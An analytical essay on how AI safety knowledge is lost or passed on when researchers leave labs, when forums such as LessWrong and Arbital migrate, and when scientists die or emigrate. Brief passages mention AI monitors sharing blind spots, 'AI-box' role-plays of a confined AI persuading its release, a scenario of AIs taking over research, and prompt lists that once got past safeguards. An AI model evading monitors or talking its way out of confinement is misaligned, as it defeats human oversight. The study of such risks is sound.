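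OpenAI had already publicly defended iterative deployment in a statement that *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length. OpenAI argued that AI will improve gradually, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Robinson and OpenAI therefore agree about the method but disagree about whether its failures will stay small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, so releasing products in careful steps would not have prevented it. That supports Robinson's broader complaint that OpenAI relies on fixing things after they go wrong.

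Other parts of the essay were new. Robinson wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running nuclear reactors or keeping the financial system stable. This is only one man's experience, but he had coordinated a dozen safety reports, so he had probably met most of the people responsible for safety.

He also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, although he had joined only in 2023. Fast hiring explains part of this. If a company doubled its staff every year, fewer than 9% of its employees would have been there for three and a half years, even if nobody had left. Few people at OpenAI can explain from memory why the company made a decision in 2022.

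Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to push for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. People that busy probably also don't have time to write down what they know.

Robinson wants frontier labs to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of safeguards. Layers help most when they fail independently. If they do, two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. But if both are AI monitors with the same blind spot, they could miss almost one in 100. Engineers can estimate such risks for a reactor because they understand its parts, and nobody understands a large AI model nearly as well. Robinson seems to accept this, since he also called for a new science of controlling AI agents (The News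 International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes the former staffer's view that AI companies don't know how to work as carefully as such safeguards require, "but other people do". If much of what those people know is tacit, a lab would have to hire them to gain that knowledge.

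OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin notes that it shelved the launch of Astra that same week after the model failed safety tests. Pusateri also said OpenAI was tightening security in its test environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring. These measures are mostly technical, but Robinson had complained about whom OpenAI hires and how fast they have to work.

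In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall considered how far to trust Robinson. Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, so he knew the technical work mainly through the people he wrote about. Marshall valued him as a witness because he came from policy circles and joined OpenAI doubting both the industry's promises and its critics' warnings of catastrophe. After three years there, Robinson could no longer rule out the warnings. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions about intelligence and "rogue" AI. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a PR firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

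In the essay, Robinson wanted the debate to go beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture inside AI companies, though he thought much of the pressure to change would have to come from outside. After watching Ezra Klein interview him for The New York Times, however, Marshall summarised his basic argument as a case for government regulation. Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that Robinson again called the culture "broken" when he spoke to NPR.

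News coverage of the essay mentions no specific argument over any of the 12 launch reports. Whoever writes the thirteenth would want to know which test results people argued about and what they left out for lack of time. Robinson's confidentiality obligations may well forbid him to share this outside OpenAI.

### Other accounts of decisions and culture

Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter on 9 February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He had shared the letter with his colleagues, who could presumably think of the examples he had in mind, but outsiders could not tell from it which decisions had made him unhappy.

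Hitzig was much more specific in an essay published the same week, in which she objected to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had confided in ChatGPT freely, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected these promises to erode because advertising would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. She also suggested alternatives, such as having an independent trust control users' data.

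The plan and the promises were already public, so Hitzig's contribution was an insider's judgement of whether OpenAI would do what it had promised. Outsiders can check that judgement later by comparing the company's advertising rules with its 2026 promises. Barrett treated both resignations as raising questions about commercial pressure. Hitzig complained about that pressure explicitly, but it is at most a possible reading of Sharma's letter.

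Leike's May 2024 thread contained one concrete disclosure, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but he gave no figures. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to bring about the cultural change the company needed, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%. Outsiders learned more about how OpenAI allocated computing power to the team from journalists than from anything Leike published under his own name.

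In his essay on leaving OpenAI, Brundage warned that no lab was ready for AGI and added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Many outsiders already believed that the labs were not ready, but they could not have known that the leaders might privately agree.

In March 2025, Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). In 2019 the company had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Its later statement on iterative deployment gave this as an example of an approach it had since abandoned, which it said had led it to treat such systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, argued that it was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released larger versions in stages and shared what it learned at each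 one.

Outsiders can check the dates of those releases, but they need someone who was there to explain what OpenAI was trying to do, and by 2025 many of the people who could had left. When former staff know a company's history better than its current employees do, the company may be able to recover that knowledge only through a public argument.

### Forecasts and policy proposals

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner extrapolated from past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He also urged AI companies to protect their secrets much better and expected the American government to take charge of the most advanced work. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, the essay gave readers his judgement about which trends mattered, without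 drawing on OpenAI's files.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote "AI 2027" as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. It has two endings, one disastrous for humanity. Readers can't tell which details come from Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI. His skill at forecasting does not seem to depend on that experience, because he published a similar year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before he worked there.

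Shorter forecasts are even harder to use. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports a post in which Adler called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and later chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will wipe out humanity at around 50%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar prediction when he quit in September 2026. The News International objects that nobody can test such predictions.

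A reader who trusts Irving learns from his number that a person with unusual access came away very worried. But the number does not show whether something he saw in a test worried him or an argument that anyone could read online. Someone who wanted to reduce the danger would need to know which it was.

The policy proposals depend less on inside knowledge. Several outsiders have also proposed that AI companies copy nuclear power plants. Robinson added evidence that his own employer had not hired the people who would know how to do this.

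### Who writes and who stays silent

Most people who leave an AI company publish nothing about it beyond a polite farewell. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted friendly messages when they left in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig, though Tech Brew points out that half of the founding team had left by then. Of the ten people who stopped leading safety work at OpenAI between May 2024 and August 2026, only Leike and Brundage wrote any of the eight pieces.

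Published accounts can make former staff look more critical than they are. Suppose 100 people leave, and 20 of them have serious concerns. If six of those 20 write about their concerns and only two of the other 80 write anything, three-quarters of the published pieces will be critical, though only a fifth of the leavers were. These numbers are invented, since nobody has surveyed people who left quietly. Published accounts could also understate criticism if people with the worst stories are the most afraid of being sued.

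PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that people leaving OpenAI often blame changes in its culture and a lack of investment in safety. Their agreement is better evidence than a single complaint, but they knew each other and read each other's posts. Their complaints also differ. According to Fortune (2024), Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left in May 2024, suggested that the company was sowing division among its teams.

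Some former staff had personal reasons to be critical. Aschenbrenner published two months after OpenAI fired him, and Leike wrote after losing a long argument over the company's priorities. That does not make either of them wrong, and later reporting supported what Leike said about computing power.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Robinson wrote after the Hugging Face attack, when it was already clear that something had gone wrong. An internal memo from before the attack would be better evidence that staff had foreseen the danger, but any such memo would belong to OpenAI.

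Former staff's knowledge of current practice also goes out of date quickly. Leike described a team that OpenAI dissolved within days. If the changes Pusateri listed take effect, parts of Robinson's account could be wrong within a year, and he would no longer be there to notice. Knowledge of past decisions lasts much longer, as Brundage showed when he corrected OpenAI about events six years earlier.

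Eight pieces are too few to show how common each kind of writing is. Five of the eight are accounts of decisions and culture, but even in a random sample, that would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 90%. If 30% of all such writing were technical, a random sample of eight would still include no technical piece about one time in 17. This sample isn't random, because the pieces became well known partly through newspaper coverage, and newspapers are more interested in a resignation than in a better way to test a model. Seven of the eight lead authors came from OpenAI, so the sample provides very little evidence about Anthropic and none about Google DeepMind.

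### Technical papers from new employers

Former staff publish technical know-how, but mostly in research papers for their next employer. If the sample had included papers, technical know-how might well have been the largest of the four kinds, because researchers write papers as part of their jobs and most never write a resignation essay. Accounts of decisions and culture therefore lead only in writing for the general public.

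Leike explained in a 2024 thread why he left OpenAI, and he has since published research. His 2026 paper on automated weak-to-strong research, written with Kirchner and others at Anthropic, describes how a method works, how well it did and what it cost, and readers can run the code. A researcher can build on the paper without trusting Leike's motives or memory, which is a large advantage over any of the eight pieces.

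However, the paper covers experiments at Anthropic, and Anthropic had to be willing to publish them. Neither the thread nor the paper includes anything the Superalignment team tried and abandoned without publishing, and OpenAI is unlikely to let a competitor's employee describe that work. Sandberg did not face this restriction when he explained in FHI's final report why some of its projects had stopped.

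## Moving the contents of closed forums, wikis and mailing lists

Many early ideas about AI risk never became papers. Researchers argued about them on mailing lists, blogs and forums, and several of those sites have since closed or moved. Preserving such a site requires saving more than its articles.

A copy of the articles alone would leave out reasons given in comments, such as Abram Demski's explanation of why he had lost interest in the approach that ran into Löb's theorem. Links matter too when posts rely on one another. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Overcoming Bias*, calls his daily posts on human rationality "heavily interdependent", supplies a graph of which posts rely on which, and suggests reading them in the order he wrote them. A wiki's edit history shows who wrote each part of a page and what later editors took out. Votes roughly record what readers thought of an idea at the time, and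 dates help show who had it first.

### Five moves, and a list that stayed put

| Date | From | To | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias | LessWrong | Yudkowsky |
| March 2018 | The first LessWrong | LessWrong 2.0 | The new site's team, with Trike, which ran the old one |
| 2018 | Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | AI Alignment Forum | LessWrong team |
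| From September 2020 | Old LessWrong wiki | LessWrong's tag and wiki pages | LessWrong team and volunteers |
| By February 2025 | Arbital | LessWrong | LessWrong team and MIRI |

Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, from August 2007 to May 2009. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, LessWrong opened a test version in February 2009 with none of the old posts. Yudkowsky then moved his own posts to the new site so that it would have something to read, and the old addresses redirected to the new ones.

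LessWrong was nearly deserted by 2015. According to *Leaving beta*, the main plan at one point was to archive it as static pages that need almost no maintenance. A new team instead rebuilt the site and asked veteran users whether the new version should replace the old one. *LW Migration Announcement* reports that of the 376 users who could vote, 102 voted to move and 15 to archive. The schedule for 22 March 2018 allowed one hour between Trike's snapshot of the database and the switch to the new server, and the latest posts were to finish loading afterwards.

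Most of the content survived the move, but a user noted in the comments on *Leaving beta* that old polls had disappeared, including their questions and results. Some links to individual comments also stopped working. The old site could show a comment on its own page, even if the post's author had deleted the post. The new site could only link to a comment within the post's full list of comments, and deleted posts no longer had that list. At least one major early contributor had deleted everything he wrote, so this affected a good deal of other people's discussion.

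MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 18 March 2015 for technical work on its research problems (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Three years later, many of the forum's researchers were posting on LessWrong instead. One who had stayed complained in *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong* that it was impossible to follow them there without combing through unrelated posts. The LessWrong team built the AI Alignment Forum on LessWrong's code, began testing it in July 2018 and launched it on 29 October. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. The complaint and its replies are now on the Alignment Forum, along with other posts from the old site.

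Moving the old LessWrong wiki took more judgement. One member of the team reviewed about 600 pages and decided what to do with each. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 76 that became new tags (labels that readers can attach to posts), 111 to be merged with existing tags, and 386 that became ordinary wiki pages. One of the 386 was "Utility Indifference", the subject of Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report for FHI.

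For the 111, the software put the old page's edit history before the tag's but didn't change the tag's current text. Until somebody combined the two texts by hand, the history made it look as if an editor had deliberately deleted the old one. The team member also missed at least one page, "Adversarial process", which a reader noticed, and found no reason for the omission in the planning spreadsheet. *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* puts the clean-up at dozens of hours, even after the automatic part.

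Nobody moved the contents of SL4, an email list about superintelligence and other radical technologies that had branched off from the Extropians list. By 2011 LessWrong was about 1,000 times as active, and a member proposed formally closing SL4. Others wanted to be sure its archive would stay online, partly for its reports of "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

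The archive survives as plain web pages at the list's own address. A volunteer offered to copy it to Google Groups but needed the original emails in a standard mailbox file. The volunteer had asked Yudkowsky for one years earlier and got no reply. Another member supplied a copy of the web pages, but someone would first have had to convert them back into emails. The archive therefore still depends on somebody paying for the domain name, which cost roughly $8 a year in 2011.

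### How to move a site: the case of Arbital

Arbital was harder to move than any of these because much of its content was in features that no other site had. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2014, and its developers hoped it would become Wikipedia's successor. They first tried to build a site for intuitive explanations of mathematics, then one for online debate. *What's up with Arbital?* reports that neither worked, the first because too few people would spend the time to write good explanations. By the time the project ended in 2017, Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words there, mostly on alignment. In its last years the site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in.

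A move starts with a full export of the database. Copying the visible pages is easier but loses whatever they don't display. The missing polls show why the original export is worth keeping even after the new site works. A full export also contains data that should stay private. Trike's copies of LessWrong included private messages and email addresses, so the new team could not have published them without first removing this data. For Arbital, the team moved only the public content.

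The next step is to get permission, because the people who run a site usually don't own what others wrote on it. Yudkowsky released his page about the Overcoming Bias posts under a licence that lets anyone copy it with credit but not alter it. That is enough for an archive but not for a wiki, which others need to be able to edit. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* partly addresses this with editing norms. Anyone may propose changes to the imported pages, but the team sets a higher bar for edits to good ones, especially those in a single author's voice.

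It is harder to decide what to do about deleted posts. One LessWrong user argued that an author who deletes his posts may want the replies hidden too, since they show what he wrote. Another answered that the posts had been public, and that much of the value was in side discussions among other people. The team decided to repair the links because it had promised voters that old links would keep working.

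The next job is to match old accounts with new ones, so that people keep credit for their work and can correct it. LessWrong could not carry over passwords because the old and new sites scrambled them differently for storage. It merged accounts by email address instead, and *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* asked users who had never given an address to add one in time, but a bug stopped some of the new addresses from registering. Arbital's imported pages show their authors' original user names. *Arbital as single conversational locus* still credits "alexei" and "Eric B" and has its 2016 date, though a reader would need to know the community to tell who they are.

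Then somebody has to convert the features. LessWrong's developers rebuilt some of Arbital's for the whole site and kept others only on the imported pages:

| Arbital feature | Purpose | On LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Alternative pages on one subject, which readers choose by tab | Rebuilt |
| Summaries | Short previews that appear when a reader points at a link | Rebuilt |
| Red links | Links to pages that nobody has written yet | Rebuilt |
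| Likes | Readers' approval, under their own names | Rebuilt in a similar form |
| Claims | Statements to which readers could assign a probability | Revived from a similar old LessWrong feature |
| Paths and prerequisites | The order in which to learn a subject | Read-only, on imported pages |

The read-only features were a sensible compromise. A reader can still follow an Arbital path through a subject, but nobody can use the feature for new pages, so the paths will slowly go out of date.

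Formulas need the same care. Mathematicians usually write them in LaTeX, a plain-text notation that software turns into symbols. Authors on the Agent Foundations forum could write an essay in another program and paste it in. When the Alignment Forum was in testing, its editor hid the plain text, and copies of a formula stayed linked, so changing one changed the other without warning. A researcher who relied heavily on LaTeX reported these faults, and the developers later offered a plain-text editor that accepted LaTeX. Someone without that researcher's experience could have missed the faults.

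Redirects, which send readers from old addresses to new ones, can break long after a move. At some point links to the Agent Foundations forum stopped working, including those in many posts on decision theory. Users worked out in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* that the redirect still sent people to the Alignment Forum but used the old site's page number, which wasn't valid there. The team repaired the redirect, including for links to single comments. For Arbital, the team planned to redirect the old addresses once Yudkowsky approved, and warned that this might require further changes to the new pages.

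A frozen copy protects against mistakes in any of these steps. LessWrong kept its old wiki online at a separate address, where *2009 Articles* still lists that year's posts. Arbital had a copy more through luck than through its owners' planning, because GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, had hosted one for years. That copy lacked the lens tabs and the claims but loaded quickly, and people linked to it while the original was failing. Arbital also survives in another static copy, which can list its pages by number of likes.

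The last step is to check a sample of pages against the frozen copy. After the 2018 move, LessWrong's team watched its traffic statistics for failures and asked users to report problems. This finds faults on popular pages quickly, but a page that one researcher needs every three years could stay broken that long. If 3% of pages are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty page. But if the fault affects only polls, and 0.5% of pages have a poll, the same sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. It is better to sample pages with each special feature separately, and to include long discussions and deleted posts.

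### Link decay and the limits of web archives

Even a careful move preserves only the site itself, not the outside pages it links to, which nobody is looking after. A 2024 Pew Research Center study sampled almost a million web pages and found that 38% of those that had existed in 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of those from 2023. Of all the pages in the sample, 25% had disappeared, most of them from websites that still worked (16%) rather than along with the whole site (9%). Reorganising a site can break links just as closing it can.

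A 2021 study by Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues at Harvard checked links from New York Times articles to specific pages on other sites. A quarter of the links no longer worked. The share was 6% for links from 2018 and 72% for links from 1998. Over the longest periods they cover, both studies imply a loss of about 5% a year. At that rate, a post from 2008 would have lost about 60% of its outside links by 2026. Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment forums. These forums link heavily to each other, so they depend more than most sites on redirects maintained by a few people.

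The writer Gwern Branwen describes one defence against dead links in *Archiving URLs*. A program tests every link on his website each month, so he learns that a page is gone while search engines and archives may still have copies. The method relies on websites reporting missing pages correctly. For a time, the new LessWrong returned a success code for pages that did not exist, so a simple checker would have counted those links as working.

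The Internet Archive has saved a great deal of this material, but mostly by visiting pages automatically, which can leave gaps. During the LessWrong move, a user warned that it might have missed comments added after its last visit, deeply nested replies that appeared only after a click on "continue this thread", and parts of the longest discussions, which needed a click on "load more comments". The EA Forum had a similar problem. In its *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, CEA had promised to move the forum to LessWrong's code with its content, accounts and redirects. After the change, a user complained that the Internet Archive no longer seemed to save posts properly.

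Web archives normally capture only what an anonymous visitor can see, so they miss pages behind a login. Coverage of public sites is also uneven. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies endangered websites, lists 150 sites about life extension and related ideas as saved and 85 as not yet saved, though other archives may have some of the 85.

### What no export contains

When LessWrong announced the Arbital import, readers disagreed about what a "lens" was. One thought it was a single author's view of a subject, while another remembered lenses as versions for different audiences, such as one for programmers and one for everyone else. Arbital's regular users presumably knew, and had no reason to explain it on every page. Many arguments on the old forums must also leave context unexplained, because the participants often knew each other and wrote for people who had followed earlier discussions.

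Sometimes a participant can supply the missing context later. One of Arbital's developers wrote a long history of the project, which explains decisions that a perfect copy of the website would not. Three others involved in the project checked the text, but the developer warned that most of the events were at least a year old and the dates were hazy.

Other discussions happened in channels that the public copy never included. While volunteers were merging the old LessWrong wiki, the team invited them to a private Slack chat workspace to discuss problems. The wiki's history records which sentences they kept, but their reasons may exist only in those chats. LessWrong's public content has many backups, but when a user asked about offline backups, a staff member knew of none for the private content, except perhaps some old copies on a laptop or cloud drive.

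The Extropians list has the largest known gap. Volunteers have made much of it searchable, but *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes a reader's remark that there is a gap of about a year and a half between its two public archives. The earliest messages are missing too. The list was at first open only to paying members, and a member recalled in 1999 that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999) was appalled that up to five years of discussion might be gone. Some early members may still have the emails on an old disk, but they had agreed not to share them.

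## Whether closures destroy knowledge or redistribute it

People who write about closed research groups disagree about how much knowledge is lost for good. Some expect most of what a group knew to be lost when it closes, while others expect that knowledge to turn up elsewhere, perhaps where it is put to better use. The early Extropians emails may be an example of permanent loss.

### The two positions

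The argument that closures destroy knowledge is strongest in a small field. When one of 50 similar laboratories closes, the other 49 know roughly what it knew, but in AI safety there may be no other group with the same knowledge. After he left MIRI, Abram Demski knew of nobody else from the early days who still worked on tiling. Suppose that anyone who knows a method has a 30% chance of giving up the subject within five years. A method known to only one person then has a 30% chance of being lost, compared with about 0.2% for a method known to five people who decide independently. If all five work at the same institute, its closure weakens that protection because they all have to look for new work at the same time.

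Moving people to new jobs also can't preserve team-specific capital or the group's value as a template. Judgement may disappear more slowly. Like the judgement of weapons designers, it could be lost if a safety group's members all find jobs but never train anyone in their old subject.

Much of the case for redistribution comes from Sandberg in FHI's final report. He was sad to see the institute close and thought it could have achieved far more, but took comfort that it "did not live past its time". Organisations can lose their purpose and go on using money and staff that newer ones need. He also wrote that FHI had shown "great fitness in propagating successors", though he admitted that many are unlike FHI or have different goals.

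By design, FHI looked for neglected topics, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and let others take over once a topic was established. For example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed a way to estimate how many jobs automation could replace, and the research continued in a separate Oxford programme on employment. If a group has already handed on its best work, closing it loses little and frees the remaining people and money.

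However, most of the successors Sandberg could point to, including LessWrong and the independent governance team, began while FHI was open. They are evidence that an active institute can start others, which is a reason to keep it open. FHI also could not hire anyone in its last four years, so it is hard to tell whether it had become stale.

### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have tested parts of both positions by studying whole areas of science. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors and compared almost all of them with similar co-authors of stars who had not died. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, though the drop became clear only after three or four years.

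The end of active collaborations cannot explain all of the loss. On average, more than nine years had passed since a co-author last published with the star, and close collaborators did not lose significantly more than casual ones. The loss was greater for co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's. It was no greater when the star or the star's co-authors had recently sat on a panel that awarded grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

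That supports the case for destruction, but *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) later found that other people filled the gap. The study compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 star scientists had been publishing before they died with similar subfields whose stars had lived. Software grouped papers by content, so each subfield could include people who had never worked with the star. After a star died, papers by collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%.

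Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand. In a subfield that produced 100 papers a year, they would write about two fewer and everyone else nearly eight more. The direct estimate of the overall change is a 5.2% rise, but it is too uncertain to rule out no change.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little work in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. But they drew on newer research from elsewhere, and most of the additional papers did not cite the star, so the subfield recovered largely without using what the star knew. This kind of recovery can help answer the subfield's questions, but it does little to explain why the star abandoned an experiment.

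The newcomers did not publish more in total either. They wrote less in other subfields, so the extra papers partly replaced work they would have done there. Safety research could still benefit if people moved into it from less urgent subjects, but less work would be done in those subjects.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Subfields grew most after a death if the star's own research had been losing momentum, which supports Sandberg's worry about organisations that last too long. However, most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, so a long career was not a reliable sign that a star was holding a subfield back.

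Outsiders may take longer to replace a safety team than to replace a biologist who has died. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders probably have an advantage in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment. A philosopher can take up many of FHI's questions with little more than a library, but an outsider cannot study an unreleased OpenAI model. Outsiders may well also see a change of course like MIRI's as a verdict on the research, which they would not do with a scientist's death.

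### When scientists leave or governments expel them

An expulsion is more like a team's breakup than a death is, because expelled people can resume their work elsewhere. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study the people and departments the scientists left behind.

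*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used records from 1925 to 1938 to follow physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. Losing colleagues at their own university did not make them less productive, even when those colleagues were very good. If this applied to OpenAI, the safety researchers who stayed could be as productive as before, though modern AI projects involve much more teamwork than most research did in the 1930s.

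Students were more vulnerable. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, examined the careers of mathematics PhD students whose universities had lost professors. He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of becoming a full professor by 10. That increase is roughly the step from an average department to one better than five-sixths of the others.

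This is better evidence that closures destroy knowledge than the result for colleagues is. Established researchers have already learned how to choose a problem, while newcomers still need someone to teach them. FHI's young researchers might therefore have needed its senior staff more than the senior staff needed each other.

Whole departments also suffered. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities during the Second World War. A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced it by a quarter as much, and output later recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing average ones. Frontier AI research depends more on equipment than most science did then, so the difference between losing people and losing equipment may be smaller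 at an AI company.

The finding that individual colleagues did as well as before does not rule out a lasting loss of total output. The dismissed scientists no longer published from Germany, and their universities would have needed equally good replacements to make up for the loss. Similarly, each remaining safety researcher at an AI company might write as many papers as before, while the company produced fewer overall and newcomers learned less.

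Other countries gained some of what German universities lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, compared American patents in the fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, and NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it remained high into the 1950s. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. American inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive.

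An ordinary change of job has milder effects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, studied 9,483 leading American life scientists, of whom 2,894 had moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away. They compared citations to work the movers had published before they moved with citations to similar work by scientists who stayed.

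Researchers near the old institution cited the movers' papers as often as before, while researchers near the new one cited them more. By the end of the period, the movers' old papers had more than twice as many citations near the new institution as the other scientists' papers had in a distant place chosen at random. Some of that difference existed before the move, presumably because institutions tend to hire people whose work they already know.

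Patents fared worse than papers, with inventors near the old institution citing the mover's existing patents less and less for at least ten years. This decline may have begun before the move, in which case some scientists perhaps left because local companies were losing interest. But the pattern fits the disk drive industry, where other companies made less use of an invention once the company that made it was gone. A published paper seems to remain useful after its author leaves, while turning an invention into a product may depend more on having the inventor nearby.

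Personal contact still matters despite the internet. The rise in citations near the new institution was almost four times as large for papers published from 1995 onwards as for earlier ones, though other things also changed over that time. Azoulay and colleagues left out scientists who moved into industry, so their results are a better guide to Demski's later career than to a researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic.

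### Why the results seem to conflict

Each side can find support in these studies because the studies count different things. A study that follows a star researcher's friends will show a loss that a study of the whole subfield may miss, and neither will show the gain in a subject the friends later moved to.

| What happened | What the study counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 112 stars died suddenly | Papers by their co-authors | Gains by people who never worked with them |
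| 452 stars died | Papers on their topics | Whether newcomers know what the star knew |
| German universities lost scientists | Output of colleagues who stayed | Output of those who left |
| German universities lost mathematics professors | PhD students' careers | What the professors taught students abroad |
| German universities lost scientists or buildings | Research output at home | What the dismissed scientists achieved abroad |
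| Émigré chemists came to the United States | American patents in their fields | What Germany lost |
| Scientists changed institution | Citations to their earlier work | Anything they had never published |

Nobody has calculated the net effect of Germany's losses and America's gains, which are measured in different units, so the studies don't show whether the world as a whole lost knowledge. They also measure unwritten knowledge only through its effects. If a star scientist died without teaching anyone a laboratory trick, the loss would reduce these figures only if someone wrote fewer papers without it.

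Which outcome to measure after a closure in AI safety depends on the purpose. A funder who wants somebody to work on a neglected problem should care most about whether newcomers take it up. A researcher about to repeat an old experiment needs the people or records from the first attempt, and a growing field may still have neither.

### Does safety knowledge go out of date anyway?

AI changes quickly, so some of what a safety team knows would soon lose its value even if the team stayed together. This suggests that losing it does less harm than it would in a slower field. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026), a study of laboratories, gives this idea some indirect support. It found that scientists had a lasting drop in output when they lost equipment and material they had made for their own research because of an accident or other adverse event. But scientists in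 older laboratories, whose specialised equipment was presumably more out of date, were more likely to change direction and recover.

Whether ageing reduces the cost depends on how long the knowledge is missing. Suppose a piece of knowledge is worth 100 in its first year. If its value then halves every year, its total value over time is

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200.

Suppose a closed team's knowledge would have been worth 100 in the first year after the closure. If its value halves each year in a fast-moving field, losing it permanently means losing a total of 200. If its value falls by only 10% a year in a slower field, the total is 1,000, or five times as much. But if a successor can rebuild the knowledge in a year, the loss is 100 in both fields, so faster ageing reduces the permanent loss but not the loss from a one-year gap.

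The argument is strongest for tools and data. Code for testing a 2022 model may be useless once nobody runs that model. The argument also applies to documents and personal memories about particular models, such as a list of prompts that once got past a safeguard.

Other knowledge ages much more slowly. Löb's theorem is as much of an obstacle to a self-modifying agent as it was when MIRI first ran into it. In 2026, Anthropic built on OpenAI's weak-to-strong method from 2023. Even a failed experiment can remain important. If a method failed in 2022 because the models were too weak, the conclusion that it doesn't work may now be wrong, but a successor who knows why it failed can judge when to try again.

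Working relationships lose little value over time, since two researchers who know how to criticise each other's ideas can still do so when they work on next year's models. A good working group also remains useful as a template after its current projects are obsolete, because visitors mainly want to see how it chooses problems and trains people.

### Can AI models work it out again?

Capable AI models could also make lost results cheap to rediscover. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, far surpassed two people's best results for about $18,000. If a closed team's unpublished method was about as hard to discover, a successor might do better to run similar agents than to spend months tracking down the team's former members.

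Mathematics is particularly well suited to rediscovery, because someone can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Soares never published his solution to the original tiling problem, but the problem itself is in print. An AI model might find the same solution or a better one, and either could replace the unpublished one.

Records of failed experiments are also worth less when experiments are cheap. At $18,000 each, retesting 20 dead ends would cost $360,000. A frontier lab could easily afford that, but a small non-profit probably could not. The price should fall as models improve, so a list of failed experiments may be worth less in a few years.

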